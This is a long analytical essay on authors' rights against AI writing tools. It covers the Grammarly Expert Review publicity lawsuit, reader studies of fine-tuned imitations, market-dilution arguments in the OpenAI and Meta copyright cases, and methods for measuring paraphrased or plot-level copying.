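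False endorsement is a claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. The claimant must show that buyers are likely to think she made, sponsored or approved a product. Stephen King brought such a claim in 1992 against the makers of a film they called *Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man*. He had written a short story called "The Lawnmower Man" but had nothing to do with the film, which used little of the story. The appeals court in New York made the filmmakers drop the possessive "Stephen King's" but let them keep the credit "based upon" his story, because part of the film was based on it.

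Britain has no general right of publicity. An author there can sue for passing off if she has a reputation that attracts customers, the defendant misled the public into connecting her with its product, and this damaged her. The politician Alan Clark, who was famous for his diaries, won such a case in 1998 against the *Evening Standard*, which had been running a spoof of them under his name and photograph. The column identified its real author, but the judge found that many readers would miss this and think Clark wrote it. Clark also won under a separate rule against falsely naming someone as the author of a work. The newspaper could go on imitating him as long as it made the authorship clear enough.

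### Grammarly's experts

Angwin's lawsuit is testing how the right of publicity applies to an AI writing tool. In August 2025 Grammarly launched Expert Review for customers who paid $12 a month. The complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (Romer-Friedman and Berman, 2026), describes how it worked. A customer submitted a piece of writing, and the software displayed messages that it was finding experts and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Short comments with her name on them, such as "Sharpen the opening", appeared beside the text. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion labelled as inspired by her, and another button inserted a sample of the suggested text.

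The other "experts" included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the writer bell hooks, who died in 2021. Angwin alleges that Grammarly had asked none of the people it named. The company's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, told The Verge that the names came straight from popular language models.

Any editor might have written "Sharpen the opening." The advice didn't resemble Angwin's work at any of the four layers described earlier, so copyright wouldn't help her here, and she didn't sue under it. On 11 March 2026 she filed a proposed class action in Manhattan for herself and hundreds of others. It makes four claims: one under New York's statute, one under California's, one under California's judge-made right, and one for unjust enrichment, meaning that the company should hand over what it earned from their names.

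She made no false endorsement claim either, though she alleges that Grammarly designed the feature to make customers think the experts were involved, and that a student who got a bad grade after taking the advice might blame her. The publicity statutes she relies on don't require her to prove that anyone was fooled.

Superhuman, Grammarly's parent company, first offered to remove anyone who emailed to opt out, then announced on 11 March that it was withdrawing the feature. Mehrotra says the announcement came "well before" the lawsuit, although Times Higher Education puts both on the same day, with the announcement first. He apologised and has called Expert Review a bad feature that hardly anyone used. He also says the legal claims are "without merit", because the feature credited people, linked to their work and included a notice that they weren't involved. He considers this attribution,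 which the internet depends on, and far from impersonation.

Patel pointed out to him that Angwin is suing over the commercial use of names without consent, not over impersonation. A notice that prevents confusion doesn't amount to consent. I find Patel more convincing on this point. Superhuman could make a better argument, that newspapers and books name people without permission all the time, and selling a newspaper doesn't make every name in it a use "for the purposes of trade". The court may have to decide whether Grammarly named Angwin to credit a source or to make its advice worth paying for. Kaag thinks it was the second, and calls the experts' names "a design choice" to make the feedback seem more credible.

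Angwin can take some encouragement from a case about Reface, an app that puts users' faces onto pictures and clips of celebrities. Kyland Young, a reality television contestant, complained that the app used his likeness in watermarked free clips to advertise the paid version, which has no watermark. The company behind the app argued that copyright law displaced his claim, that the First Amendment protected the app because it transformed the material, and that it hadn't violated his right of publicity. Perkins Coie expects defendants in other AI cases to raise all three defences. Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024) reports that the trial judge refused to dismiss the case, and the appeals court let it continue. This early ruling concerned whether Young's claim was plausible, so it doesn't show that he would win.

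There were no reports of a ruling in Angwin's case by early December 2026. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John Koeltl as the judge. Superhuman now says it wants experts to build AI versions of themselves on its platform and keep 70 percent of the revenue.

### From a private prompt to a book cover

Suppose a user types "write about my divorce in the style of Marit Ashdown", reads the result and closes the window. Ashdown will probably never hear about it. The user has sold nothing, and nobody has been misled, because the only reader is the person who made the request. The company charges for its chatbot, but it didn't choose Ashdown's name or use it to attract this customer, and the story may not mention her.

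If she did hear, and complained only about the sentences, the company would answer that state law can't give her control over writing that federal copyright law leaves free for others to use. DeviantArt's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al* makes that argument against visual artists who had brought publicity claims over AI image generation. The artists later had more success in the same case with a claim about names, when the judge let them pursue Midjourney for false endorsement in August 2024. Midjourney's chief executive had publicised a list of thousands of artists whose styles its image generator could imitate.

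A company therefore takes a greater risk when it, rather than the user, brings up the author's name. If it adds a "Write like Marit Ashdown" button or puts her in an advertisement, her identity becomes part of what it is selling. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (2026) frames the dispute with Grammarly this way. Mehrotra says Expert Review gave people the same experience as asking ChatGPT or Claude to recommend experts and apply their ideas. That may be true of the advice, but the legal difference is that Grammarly built the recommendation into a paid product and displayed Angwin's name whether or not the customer had heard of her.

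The user's position also changes if they publish the divorce story. Posting it as "my attempt at a Marit Ashdown story" is honest, and American courts give creative works wide freedom to refer to real people. Fenwick's *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* explains that using a real person's likeness is less likely to violate the right of publicity when it is part of a larger expressive work. Selling the story as an e-book "for readers of Marit Ashdown" is probably safe too, since publishers routinely make such comparisons. Printing her name in large letters above the title, with "in the style of" in tiny ones, risks a claim like the one Alan Clark brought over the *Evening Standard*. If the cover names Ashdown as the author, she has a strong claim in both countries, even if the book reads nothing like her work.

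## How well do models imitate authors, and does it cost authors sales?

Laura Beers barely recognised herself in Claude's imitation of her, while many of the novelists in Collett's survey expect AI to reduce their income. Both may be right, because models imitate an author much better after training on that author's books than when asked to in a chat. Even a good imitation, though, doesn't necessarily cost the author a sale.

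Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested imitations on readers who didn't know which texts came from a machine. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods and enlarged the group of readers for the March 2026 version.

### Fifty authors and 28 human imitators

The researchers chose passages by 50 admired authors, among them Virginia Woolf, Margaret Atwood and Sally Rooney, and hired 28 writers to imitate them for $75 per imitation. Nearly all the writers came from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. For each imitation, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what happens in the target passage, then wrote the passage as the author might have, in up to 450 words. For *The Weighbridge*, the account would include the nineteen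 tonnes, the brother in the cab and the rain, and the writer would have to supply the sentences. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, received the same instructions.

For the fine-tuning, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, cut them into pieces of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each piece. They then trained a separate version of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into that author's prose. They kept the target passages out of the training data.

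Readers compared pairs of texts, one by a trained writer and one by a model. For one question, they picked the better-written text. For the other, they also saw the author's own passage and picked the text closer to its style. The readers were the 28 writers, who judged each other's work, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. Together they made 10,920 choices.

The results come as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. If readers choose the AI text in 74 of 100 comparisons, the odds for the AI text are 74 to 26, or about 2.8, and the odds for the human text are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first number by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8. A ratio of 1 is a tie, and anything below 1 favours the human writers. Because one text's win is always the other's loss, the ratio here is the square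 of the ordinary odds:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²,

where p is the share of comparisons that the AI text wins. A ratio of 8 therefore doesn't mean that readers chose the AI text eight times as often. They chose it a little under three times as often.

| Question and readers | Prompted models: odds ratio (AI text chosen) | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: odds ratio (AI text chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style, trained readers | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
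| Closer to the author's style, general readers | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Better written, trained readers | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Better written, general readers | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Chakrabarty and colleagues give the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and the rest are calculated from the formula. Trained readers chose human text between two and three times as often as text from the prompted models. The paper describes this as a six- to eight-fold preference, but those figures are odds ratios.

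Trained readers clearly disliked the prompted imitations, while general readers saw no difference in style and slightly preferred the AI's writing. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text on both style and quality. The result for style is solid, but the result for quality is weaker. Trained readers' preference on quality was small, with a margin of error from roughly 52 to 63 percent. General readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, so their 70 percent is an average of very different tastes.

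Fine-tuning seems to help partly by removing clichés. A prompted model might imitate Ashdown's short sentences but end the paragraph with a cliché such as "a silence that spoke volumes". Trained readers tended to reject texts that the detection program Pangram rated as machine-like, and the density of clichés explained about a sixth of that effect. After fine-tuning, it explained almost none. Pangram classified 97 percent of the prompted texts as AI, but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned texts and none of the human ones.

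Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost a median of $81 per author. The writers in the study would have charged around $25,000 for a manuscript that long. However, the $81 covers only raw text, and someone would still have to plan, steer and edit the book. The amount of an author's text available for fine-tuning made almost no difference to how often readers preferred the imitation, so having published little did not protect an author.

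### Who the models beat

The published study compared the models with human imitators, so nobody had to choose between a model and Junot Díaz. Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* nevertheless introduces the research by saying that creative writing students preferred AI imitations of authors such as Díaz and Sigrid Nunez "to the writers themselves". A young novelist who imitates Díaz poorly may write very well in her own style, so the results are weak evidence of how AI text would compare with a writer's own best work.

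The fine-tuned half of the experiment also used only 30 AI texts, one from each author's model, and readers compared each with three human versions. Readers preferred the AI text on style for 29 of the 30 authors, so a few lucky outputs can't explain the overall result. But the finding for any single author depends on one excerpt, and Pangram's 3 percent is one text.

Both the models and the humans also got their story from the author, so the task tested how they wrote sentences, not whether they could invent anything. An imitation of *The Weighbridge* made this way would combine Ashdown's manner with the events of one of her passages, and under Buccafusco's rule that combination infringes. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the outputs don't reproduce the copied works, and the shared wording is slight, but Salinger's biographer lost over paraphrases that also shared few words. The experiment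 didn't include tasks like the swimming-baths text, which applies Ashdown's manner to a subject she never wrote about.

An excerpt of 450 words fills about a page and a half, which is enough to show rhythm and vocabulary. But a novel also needs a coherent plot, and a habit that pleases on one page can grate after two hundred, as Ashdown's late jokes might. The researchers thought that a model couldn't yet write a coherent long narrative unaided, though they expected this to change soon.

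All three models are also several generations behind what people now use, so the results for prompting probably understate what a user gets today. A newer test is much larger but less controlled. In March 2026 *The New York Times* ran a blind quiz that put AI passages beside human ones, and Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text. People who choose to take a quiz about AI writing aren't a random sample, and preferring an AI passage doesn't mean they would mistake it for a particular author's work.

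### The judges' reasons, and Vara's seven readers

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) looked at why readers chose as they did. It uses the same design as the other paper, with 28 trained writers and 131 general readers, a smaller general group than before, so it isn't independent confirmation. The trained writers preferred human text in 82.7 percent of cases when the models worked from a prompt, but preferred AI text in 62 percent after the models were fine-tuned. Both figures are more lopsided than the other paper's odds ratios imply, perhaps because the two papers count votes differently.

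When giving their reasons, general readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, and often praised a text for being easier to follow. Trained readers wrote about narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. If most fiction buyers read like the general readers, an imitation of Ashdown could sell without satisfying anyone who knows her work well, which is close to what Beers feared.

The researchers then told 21 of the writers that they had sometimes preferred the AI text, and interviewed them. Many said they no longer trusted themselves to recognise good writing. Some decided that the value of writing must lie in the process and intention behind it rather than the quality of the text. They also wanted publishers and online platforms to require disclosure of AI text.

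Vauhini Vara, a novelist and journalist, wrote about this research in *The New Yorker* and tested a version of it on seven readers, using her own work. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite her essay as evidence that even accomplished novelists struggle to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. Seven readers are far too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, but Vara compared the imitation with the imitated author's own prose, which the larger experiment did not do.

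### Market dilution in two California rulings

Suppose anyone with $81 can produce passable imitations of Ashdown's writing. If they copy only her style, she probably can't sue over them. She could still challenge the use of her books to train the model, and under the theory of market dilution, she could count many competing AI books as harm under the fourth fair use factor.

Besides its example of thousands of AI romance novels, the Copyright Office's 2025 report says that market harm can also come from AI output that is "stylistically similar" to works in the training data. So although nobody can own a style, an author could still use a model's imitation of hers in court, as evidence that the developer used her books to make competitors for them.

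Vince Chhabria adopted the idea in June 2025 in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the case in which he also said that style is not copyrightable. He reasoned that "indirect substitution is still substitution", since someone who buys a machine's romance novel instead of a person's has still not bought the person's. He nevertheless ruled for Meta, because the 13 authors had offered little more than speculation about their sales. Chakrabarty and colleagues draw from his opinion four things that future authors would have to address:

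1. Can the model produce competing books, now or in the near future?
2. In which markets do the author's books sell, and do AI books compete there?
3. How much do they reduce the author's sales, and is the effect likely to grow?
4. How would the threat differ if developers were not allowed to copy the author's books?

Chhabria expected AI-generated books to hurt famous authors least. He thought Agatha Christie's readers would still want her books, but a flood of AI mysteries might keep "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that their readers preferred imitations of the distinctive, celebrated writers he thought were safe. This is a weak rebuttal because their readers never saw an author's name on a cover, and the name is a large part of what protects a famous author. A blind test is closer to the real market for an unknown novelist, whose name sells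 few books.

Two days before Chhabria's ruling, William Alsup had rejected the theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He compared the authors' complaint to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books, and held that copyright isn't concerned with that kind of competition. Chhabria thought the comparison was bad because a child who learns to write can't produce countless novels in almost no time. Alsup did refuse to excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, which is why the company paid a settlement.

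Chhabria has a point about scale, but Alsup's objection doesn't depend on the number of books. If one competing book does no harm that copyright recognises, anyone who says a million do has to explain why. Chhabria's explanation is that copyright exists to give people a reason to write, and that enough competing books could remove that reason, though one rival romance novel couldn't.

### Ordinary competition

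The dispute has since moved to New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 outside briefs for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither side. At least 44 of the 56 briefs discuss market dilution.

Authors Alliance, whose brief Kang describes, calls dilution "ordinary competition". It argues that the fourth factor is about copies that take the place of what an author actually wrote, and that a different book aimed at the same audience doesn't do that. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep non-infringing AI-assisted romances off the market, even if readers buy them instead of hers. The Association of American Publishers answers that publishers stand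 to lose revenue and visibility to books "built on the backs of their own works".

Authors Alliance's most persuasive point, which Kang quotes, is that a market dilution rule could later be used against human authors. Judges may adopt the rule because of how much AI can write, but nothing would confine it to AI. If Ashdown had copied out an older novelist's chapters to learn from them, as Franklin and Didion did with the writers they studied, that novelist's estate could point to Ashdown's sales as market harm. The estate might have trouble showing that one author's books had flooded the market, but a publisher with money for lawyers could still threaten to sue.

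The US government also opposes the theory, in a statement the Justice Department filed in the New York litigation on 1 September 2026. Sag reports that the department dismissed Chhabria's discussion as dicta, remarks he didn't need to make to decide the case, and noted that he made them "without the benefit of briefing". The department also said that its arguments apply to book authors as well as to the other plaintiffs, and warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licensing fees (United States, 2026).

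Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, likewise calls individual rights a poor fit for "speculative collective harms", but he allows that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to authors, think that fine-tuning a model on one author's books to imitate that author should not be fair use. They think training a general model has a stronger claim to fair use, because people can use such a model for many things that don't threaten any particular author.

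That distinction helps explain Chhabria's fourth question, which is the hardest for authors suing over a general model. When somebody fine-tunes GPT-4o on Ashdown's novels, the copying clearly produces the imitation. But if OpenAI had left only *The Weighbridge* out of a general model's training text, the model could probably have produced just as many gloomy factory comedies. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) says that one author's work is an "infinitesimal fraction" of the training text.

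Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that OpenAI had no need to copy their novels, because it could have built a working language model without them. It also says that the model can flood the market because it learned from high-quality prose like theirs. These claims seem to conflict, but they can both be true if books are important for a model that writes fiction and unnecessary for one that writes computer code. Even then, the benefit comes from books in general, and it's hard to say how much of the damage to Ashdown's sales comes from copying Ashdown.

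Chhabria also wrote that the first fair use factor, the purpose of the copying, would favour authors if a developer designed its model to produce works that compete with theirs. The Class Plaintiffs say OpenAI did this. They quote Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired in 2022 to improve its models' writing, as calling the displacement of authors "acceptable economic disruption". In 2025, while George R.R. Martin was suing OpenAI, Gogineni posted that his "research mission" was to have GPT write the last two books of Martin's series. One employee's posts don't prove why OpenAI trained a general-purpose model, but they make it harder to argue that nobody there was thinking about competing with novelists.

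### Print sales and Kindle charts

Microsoft told the court in September that the authors' sales show no drop attributable to its or OpenAI's models. It quotes one plaintiff, the playwright David Henry Hwang, as saying he doesn't believe the models are hurting the market for his plays. It also cites research in which the overwhelming majority of consumers said they would not buy an AI-generated book, even a much cheaper one.

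A more specific claim followed on 23 November. Microsoft found that print sales of 125 of the authors' books from before 2017 declined more slowly after ChatGPT and Copilot came out than before, according to *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026), a report by Entangled Text, which sells AI writing tools.

This is good evidence against a collapse in those books' sales, but weaker evidence against dilution. A book usually sells fastest when it is new, and its sales then level off, so age alone would slow the decline somewhat. Print sales also leave out e-books, where self-published AI fiction competes most directly. And the writers include John Grisham and Jodi Picoult, who are among the best-known novelists. On Chhabria's reasoning, they would be among the last to suffer. We can't tell from the sales of 125 old books by established writers what has happened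 to a first novelist trying to sell a romance this year.

The consumer research has a similar weakness, because readers can refuse AI books only if they can identify them. Readers in the imitation experiment weren't told which texts were AI-generated, and the detection program missed nearly all the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that courts could make clear disclosure a condition of fair use, though they acknowledge they didn't test whether disclosure would change readers' preferences. Even with disclosure, a low price might tempt some readers to buy AI books.

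The authors rely on evidence about the market as a whole. The Class Plaintiffs cite research showing that the number of new books surged after ChatGPT appeared and that AI-generated titles are reaching the top of Kindle charts in several genres. One paper found a "depressive effect" on sales of human-written books: as books with a lot of AI text took top positions, sales of books without it fell as a category. If that finding is right, it partly answers Chhabria's third question, but a fall across a category doesn't show which authors lost sales or whether the AI books imitated any of them.

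The court may not consider all of this evidence. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) reports that in a one-paragraph order on 6 October, Judge Stein threw out an additional report by the authors' expert Michael Lasinski and barred the authors from relying on a market-dilution study. This leaves them with less evidence to set against Microsoft's sales figures, though it doesn't mean the study's findings are wrong.

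Because the evidence is so incomplete, the result may depend on who bears the burden of proof. The Class Plaintiffs argue that the companies must show an absence of harm, since fair use is their defence, and that judges may infer market harm without sales data. Microsoft argues that once it had produced evidence of no harm, the authors had to answer with data of their own. Chhabria's ruling for Meta shows that authors can lose for lack of data even when the judge thinks they have the better theory.

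Entangled Text reports that, according to the November filings, the authors' expert extracted 437 verbatim passages from 43 of 212 books, about one in five, while logs from Microsoft's Copilot contained none from the 202 titles checked. As in the earlier searches of ChatGPT conversations, the expert got far more copied text than ordinary users do. The count covers only verbatim copying, so it doesn't measure how well a model imitates an author's style, and it doesn't show that readers bought an imitation instead of the original.

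Both sides have finished filing their arguments. Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) said on 24 November that the court would schedule a hearing before deciding, so Judge Stein had not yet ruled on whether market dilution counts.

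## How can copying be measured once the words have changed?

The searches of chatbot output in the New York litigation, including the one that found 437 passages, were for copied wording, which a program can find quickly and reliably. To find a close paraphrase or a borrowed plot, researchers have compared the vocabulary, meaning and events of two texts, but none of these comparisons separates what an author owns from what anyone may use.

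### Shared words

The simplest measure is the length of the longest run of identical words in two texts. The ambassador text repeats 13 words in a row from the 41-word opening of *The Weighbridge*. The longest run is two words in the officialese text ("nineteen tonnes") and the chemist text ("her brother"), and at most one in the swimming-baths text. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) divides this length by the length of the shorter text, which gives 13/41, or 32 percent, for the ambassador text.

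N-gram overlap counts every shared sequence of n words instead of only the longest run. With n set at five, the 45 words of the ambassador text contain 41 sequences (words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6 and so on). Nine of them also occur in Ashdown's opening, all inside the thirteen-word run. The other three texts share none with it. A smaller n would find more matches, but they would include phrases like "in the", which the officialese text shares with Ashdown's opening and nearly every other novel in English.

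Anyone can defeat both measures by changing a word every so often. ROUGE-L, a score that researchers first used to grade automatic summaries, is more forgiving. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, however many other words come between them. If the original has a words, the new text has b words and the subsequence has L words, then

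recall R = L / a

precision P = L / b

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2L / (a + b).

Recall is the share of the original that reappears in the new text. Precision is the share of the new text that matches the original, and F1 combines the two. For the officialese text, the subsequence is nine words long (*Pask, nineteen, tonnes, the, seventeen, the, her, had, had*). Recall is therefore 9/41 = 0.22, precision is 9/65 = 0.14 and F1 is 0.17.

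| Text | Longest shared run | Shared five-word sequences | L | Recall | Precision | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambassador | 13 words | 9 of 41 | 16 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Officialese | 2 words | 0 of 61 | 9 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Chemist | 2 words | 0 of 40 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Swimming baths | 1 word | 0 of 36 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The ambassador text scores highest on every measure, although a US court would probably find it lawful. The officialese text, which follows Ashdown sentence by sentence, scores only 0.05 more than the swimming-baths text, which takes only her style. The swimming-baths score comes from five words, *the, at, had, since* and *had*, and almost any two pieces of English prose share words like these.

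Salinger's biographer would have done worse on this test than the officialese text. His line about Wendell Willkie repeats five of Salinger's words in a row, "who makes his wife keep", and has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.43 when compared with Salinger's phrase. That is still below 0.8, the threshold researchers often use when they look for copying with this score. Two 50-word texts would need 40 matching words in the same order to reach it.

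ROUGE-L is useful only if someone already knows which passage to compare. If a paragraph were compared with the whole of *The Weighbridge*, recall would be close to zero because the paragraph is so much shorter than the novel. Precision would be misleadingly high, because a novel is long enough to contain most of any paragraph's common words in the right order.

### Shared meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a model produces to represent the meaning of a text. Developers train the model on pairs of related texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two texts with embeddings u and v, researchers usually calculate the cosine of the angle between them,

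cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. "Brother" and "sibling" count as different words in ROUGE-L, but they have similar embeddings.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, applied both kinds of measure to plot summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books. The wording barely showed that a summary and its source were related, with ROUGE-L F1 averaging only 0.19, close to the officialese text's 0.17. Embedding similarity showed the relationship more clearly, averaging 0.66.

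However, a high embedding similarity doesn't mean that one text came from the other, because embeddings represent what a text is about, and any writer is free to use the same subject. Suppose a local newspaper reported years ago that a weighbridge clerk had been fined for overstating her brother's loads of beet. An embedding model would probably place that report close to Ashdown's opening, even if neither writer had read the other. The officialese text would be close to both.

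A 2025 competition shows how often this sort of comparison goes wrong. PAN, a long-running series of shared tasks in text analysis, asked teams to find paragraphs that language models had paraphrased from one scientific paper into another. The organisers paired each paper with the one most similar to it in meaning (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*). In some prompts, they instructed the model, "The less token overlap, the better."

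A program from 2012 that looks for matching n-grams found 5 percent of the copied material. The best embedding method found 83 percent, but only 45 percent of what it flagged was copied. The papers in each pair were on closely related subjects, so this was a hard test of whether embeddings can tell a paraphrase from another text on the same topic. The n-gram program did much better on an older collection with shorter copied pieces, where 93 percent of what it flagged was copied, though it still missed most of the copying.

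An error rate like the embedding method's is acceptable if a person checks every result. It would be too high for a filter that blocks a chatbot's answers, because more than half of the blocked text would not be copied.

*Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) reports that the 2025 paraphrases were relatively easy to find with embeddings. For 2026, the organisers had language models merge two, three or four papers into a new paper, and teams had to find the sources among 100,000 candidates. The best system searched for one sentence at a time, combining embeddings with a word-matching formula that gives extra weight to rare words. On average, its first ten results included 85 percent of the true sources (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, 2026). Another team's search found 43 percent with embeddings alone and 61 percent with word matching added.

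Matching words can still help measure copying after a paraphrase, because some words are hard to replace. The organisers noticed that language models treat numbers as hard facts and rarely change them, so they also built a simple program that matches only numbers. The officialese text likewise replaces the lorry, the brother and the beet but keeps "nineteen" and "seventeen". Because Ashdown likes numbers, this kind of search would suit her books better than most novels.

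The 2026 results probably overstate slightly how well the systems work, because the organisers deliberately chose merged papers in which some trace of the sources survived. Scientific papers also contain many technical terms, which fiction mostly lacks. Even when a system names the right source, somebody still has to decide whether the new text took anything protected.

### Events and names

*CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) was the first test of whether language models copy the plots and characters of copyrighted fiction as well as its wording. It measured the two kinds of copying separately.

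In the test for literal copying, a model was given 200 words from one of 16 novels and asked to continue. Its answer counted as a copy if its ROUGE-L score against the next 50 words of the book was above 0.8.

To test for non-literal copying, the researchers used 118 novels that have plot summaries in CliffsNotes study guides. They used GPT-4 to pick out about twenty important events from each summary, and they also listed the characters' names. They gave the tested model the beginning of a story based on one of the events and told it to write an original story. *ISACL* (2025) reuses the prompts and reprints one, which calls for a story of about 500 words that is "distinct from any existing copyrighted novels". A smaller language model checked the result for each event on the list, while a program looked for the names, ignoring any that the prompt had supplied. A story counted as copying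 events if it contained more than five of them, and as copying characters if it named more than three.

The table gives the percentage of outputs over each threshold.

| Model | Near-exact wording | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, with copied strings blocked | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, with a reminder not to copy | 11.0 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
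| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The small Llama model almost never reproduced a passage, but it sometimes reproduced a plot or cast of characters. The larger model copied more of everything. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, near-exact copying fell from 2.0 to 0.4 percent, but event copying rose from 1.5 to 3.4 percent.

The third row matters most for AI companies. The researchers blocked copied strings by rejecting any next token that would complete a sequence from a protected text. This nearly eliminated literal copying but made no real difference to the copying of plots or characters. A model that can't write "Nobody had ever been hanged for beet" can still end the sentence with a different word and continue Ashdown's story.

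Reminding the basic Llama 3 not to copy did little either, but this was a harsh test because that model hasn't had the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions. The same reminder reduced event copying from 2.8 to 2.0 percent in a version of Llama 2 with that training. The training itself seems more effective than the reminder, since Llama 3 70B Instruct did far less of all three kinds of copying than the basic model. But in Mistral's Mixtral model, the training cut literal copying from 1.0 to 0.1 percent while event copying rose from 1.3 to 2.0 percent.

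These figures cover only models from 2024 or earlier. They also come from novels famous enough to have study guides, so a model is especially likely to have memorised them. The automatic check was good at recognising characters but less good at recognising events. When people reviewed a sample, about a third of the events it had reported weren't in the stories. The test also starts the model off with a scene from the book, so it doesn't measure how often a book's plot appears when a user asks only for an author's style.

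The chemist text would also fall below the thresholds. It names two characters, Connie and Mr Dunmore, and includes about two events, Connie's cheating for her brother and the chemist's demand. Both numbers are low partly because the text is short. A 500-word version that followed the rest of Ashdown's plot could exceed the event threshold, but it would exceed the character threshold only if the book had enough other named characters to borrow. If the user renamed all the characters, the character count would drop to zero, but the plot would be just as close to Ashdown's.

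Later research has mostly reused the test without improving it. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) presents a method for reducing copying by models and applies the character test to it in a small experiment. The paper reports that the method balances fluent writing against character copying better than the alternatives, but leaves a more thorough evaluation of non-literal copying to future work.

### Which story is more alike?

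A list of events leaves out how the events fit together. Other researchers have tried to measure the similarity of whole stories. Scharrenberg and Sun discuss one attempt, Jon Chun's AIStorySimilarity (2024), which compares plot, characters and themes. They point out that it would give a high score to two texts that describe the same events in completely different styles. It is therefore a reasonable tool for something like the officialese text but a poor one for imitations of style.

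The largest recent test is a competition, *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), in which computer systems had to decide which of two stories was more like a third. In one example, the third story is about Anna, who loses her purse, and Dan, who finds and returns it. In the first candidate story, Brian loses a backpack and finds it himself. In the second, Alex loses an engagement ring, and Karen finds and returns it. The second is the right answer because someone else returns the lost object, even though a purse is more like a backpack than a ring.

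The organisers used short plot summaries from Wikipedia and asked people to judge the course of action, the outcome and the abstract theme, and to ignore names and settings. Guessing would be right half the time. Simple word overlap was right 56 percent of the time, and a standard embedding model 58.5 percent. The best system based on embeddings reached 72 percent. The winning system used a language model to judge each aspect in the hard cases and combined the answers by vote. It reached 78 percent, about as good as one of the human judges.

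All these scores come from unusually difficult cases, because the organisers kept only the sets on which two commercial language models had disagreed. People found them difficult too, with agreement of 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim that a program matches human judgment of story similarity therefore means little unless the humans agree with each other.

A more serious problem for copyright is that the competition rewards the wrong kind of similarity. The judges had to ignore many of the concrete details on the lower steps of Hand's ladder, where protection is strongest. They said the abstract theme had contributed significantly to 98.6 percent of their decisions, against 69.5 percent for the course of action. But copyright doesn't protect a theme such as "one small dishonesty leads to a larger one". A system that scored perfectly in this competition might rate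 *Abie's Irish Rose* as very similar to *The Cohens and the Kellys*, even though Hand found that the film didn't infringe the play.

Systems that judged similarity well also tended to put stories of the same genre close together, with a correlation of 0.67. This would suit a recommendation service but would be awkward in a case like the one over the *Crave* books.

Training embeddings on retellings of the same story, instead of on general text, might help. *Story Embeddings* (Hatzel and Biemann, 2024) used this approach to try to give different versions of one story similar embeddings. In the 2026 competition, the resulting model was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the general model it was built from. The comparison is unfair to the retrained model, because the organisers had used it to pick the stories and so filled the test with cases that were hard for it. Even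 so, there is little evidence here that the extra training solves the problem.

### Discounting what anyone may use

Judges set aside unprotected material before they compare two works. A similarity score could do something similar by giving common features less weight. The word-matching formula in the PAN competition already does this for vocabulary: a shared "weighbridge" raises the score far more than a shared "the", which adds almost nothing.

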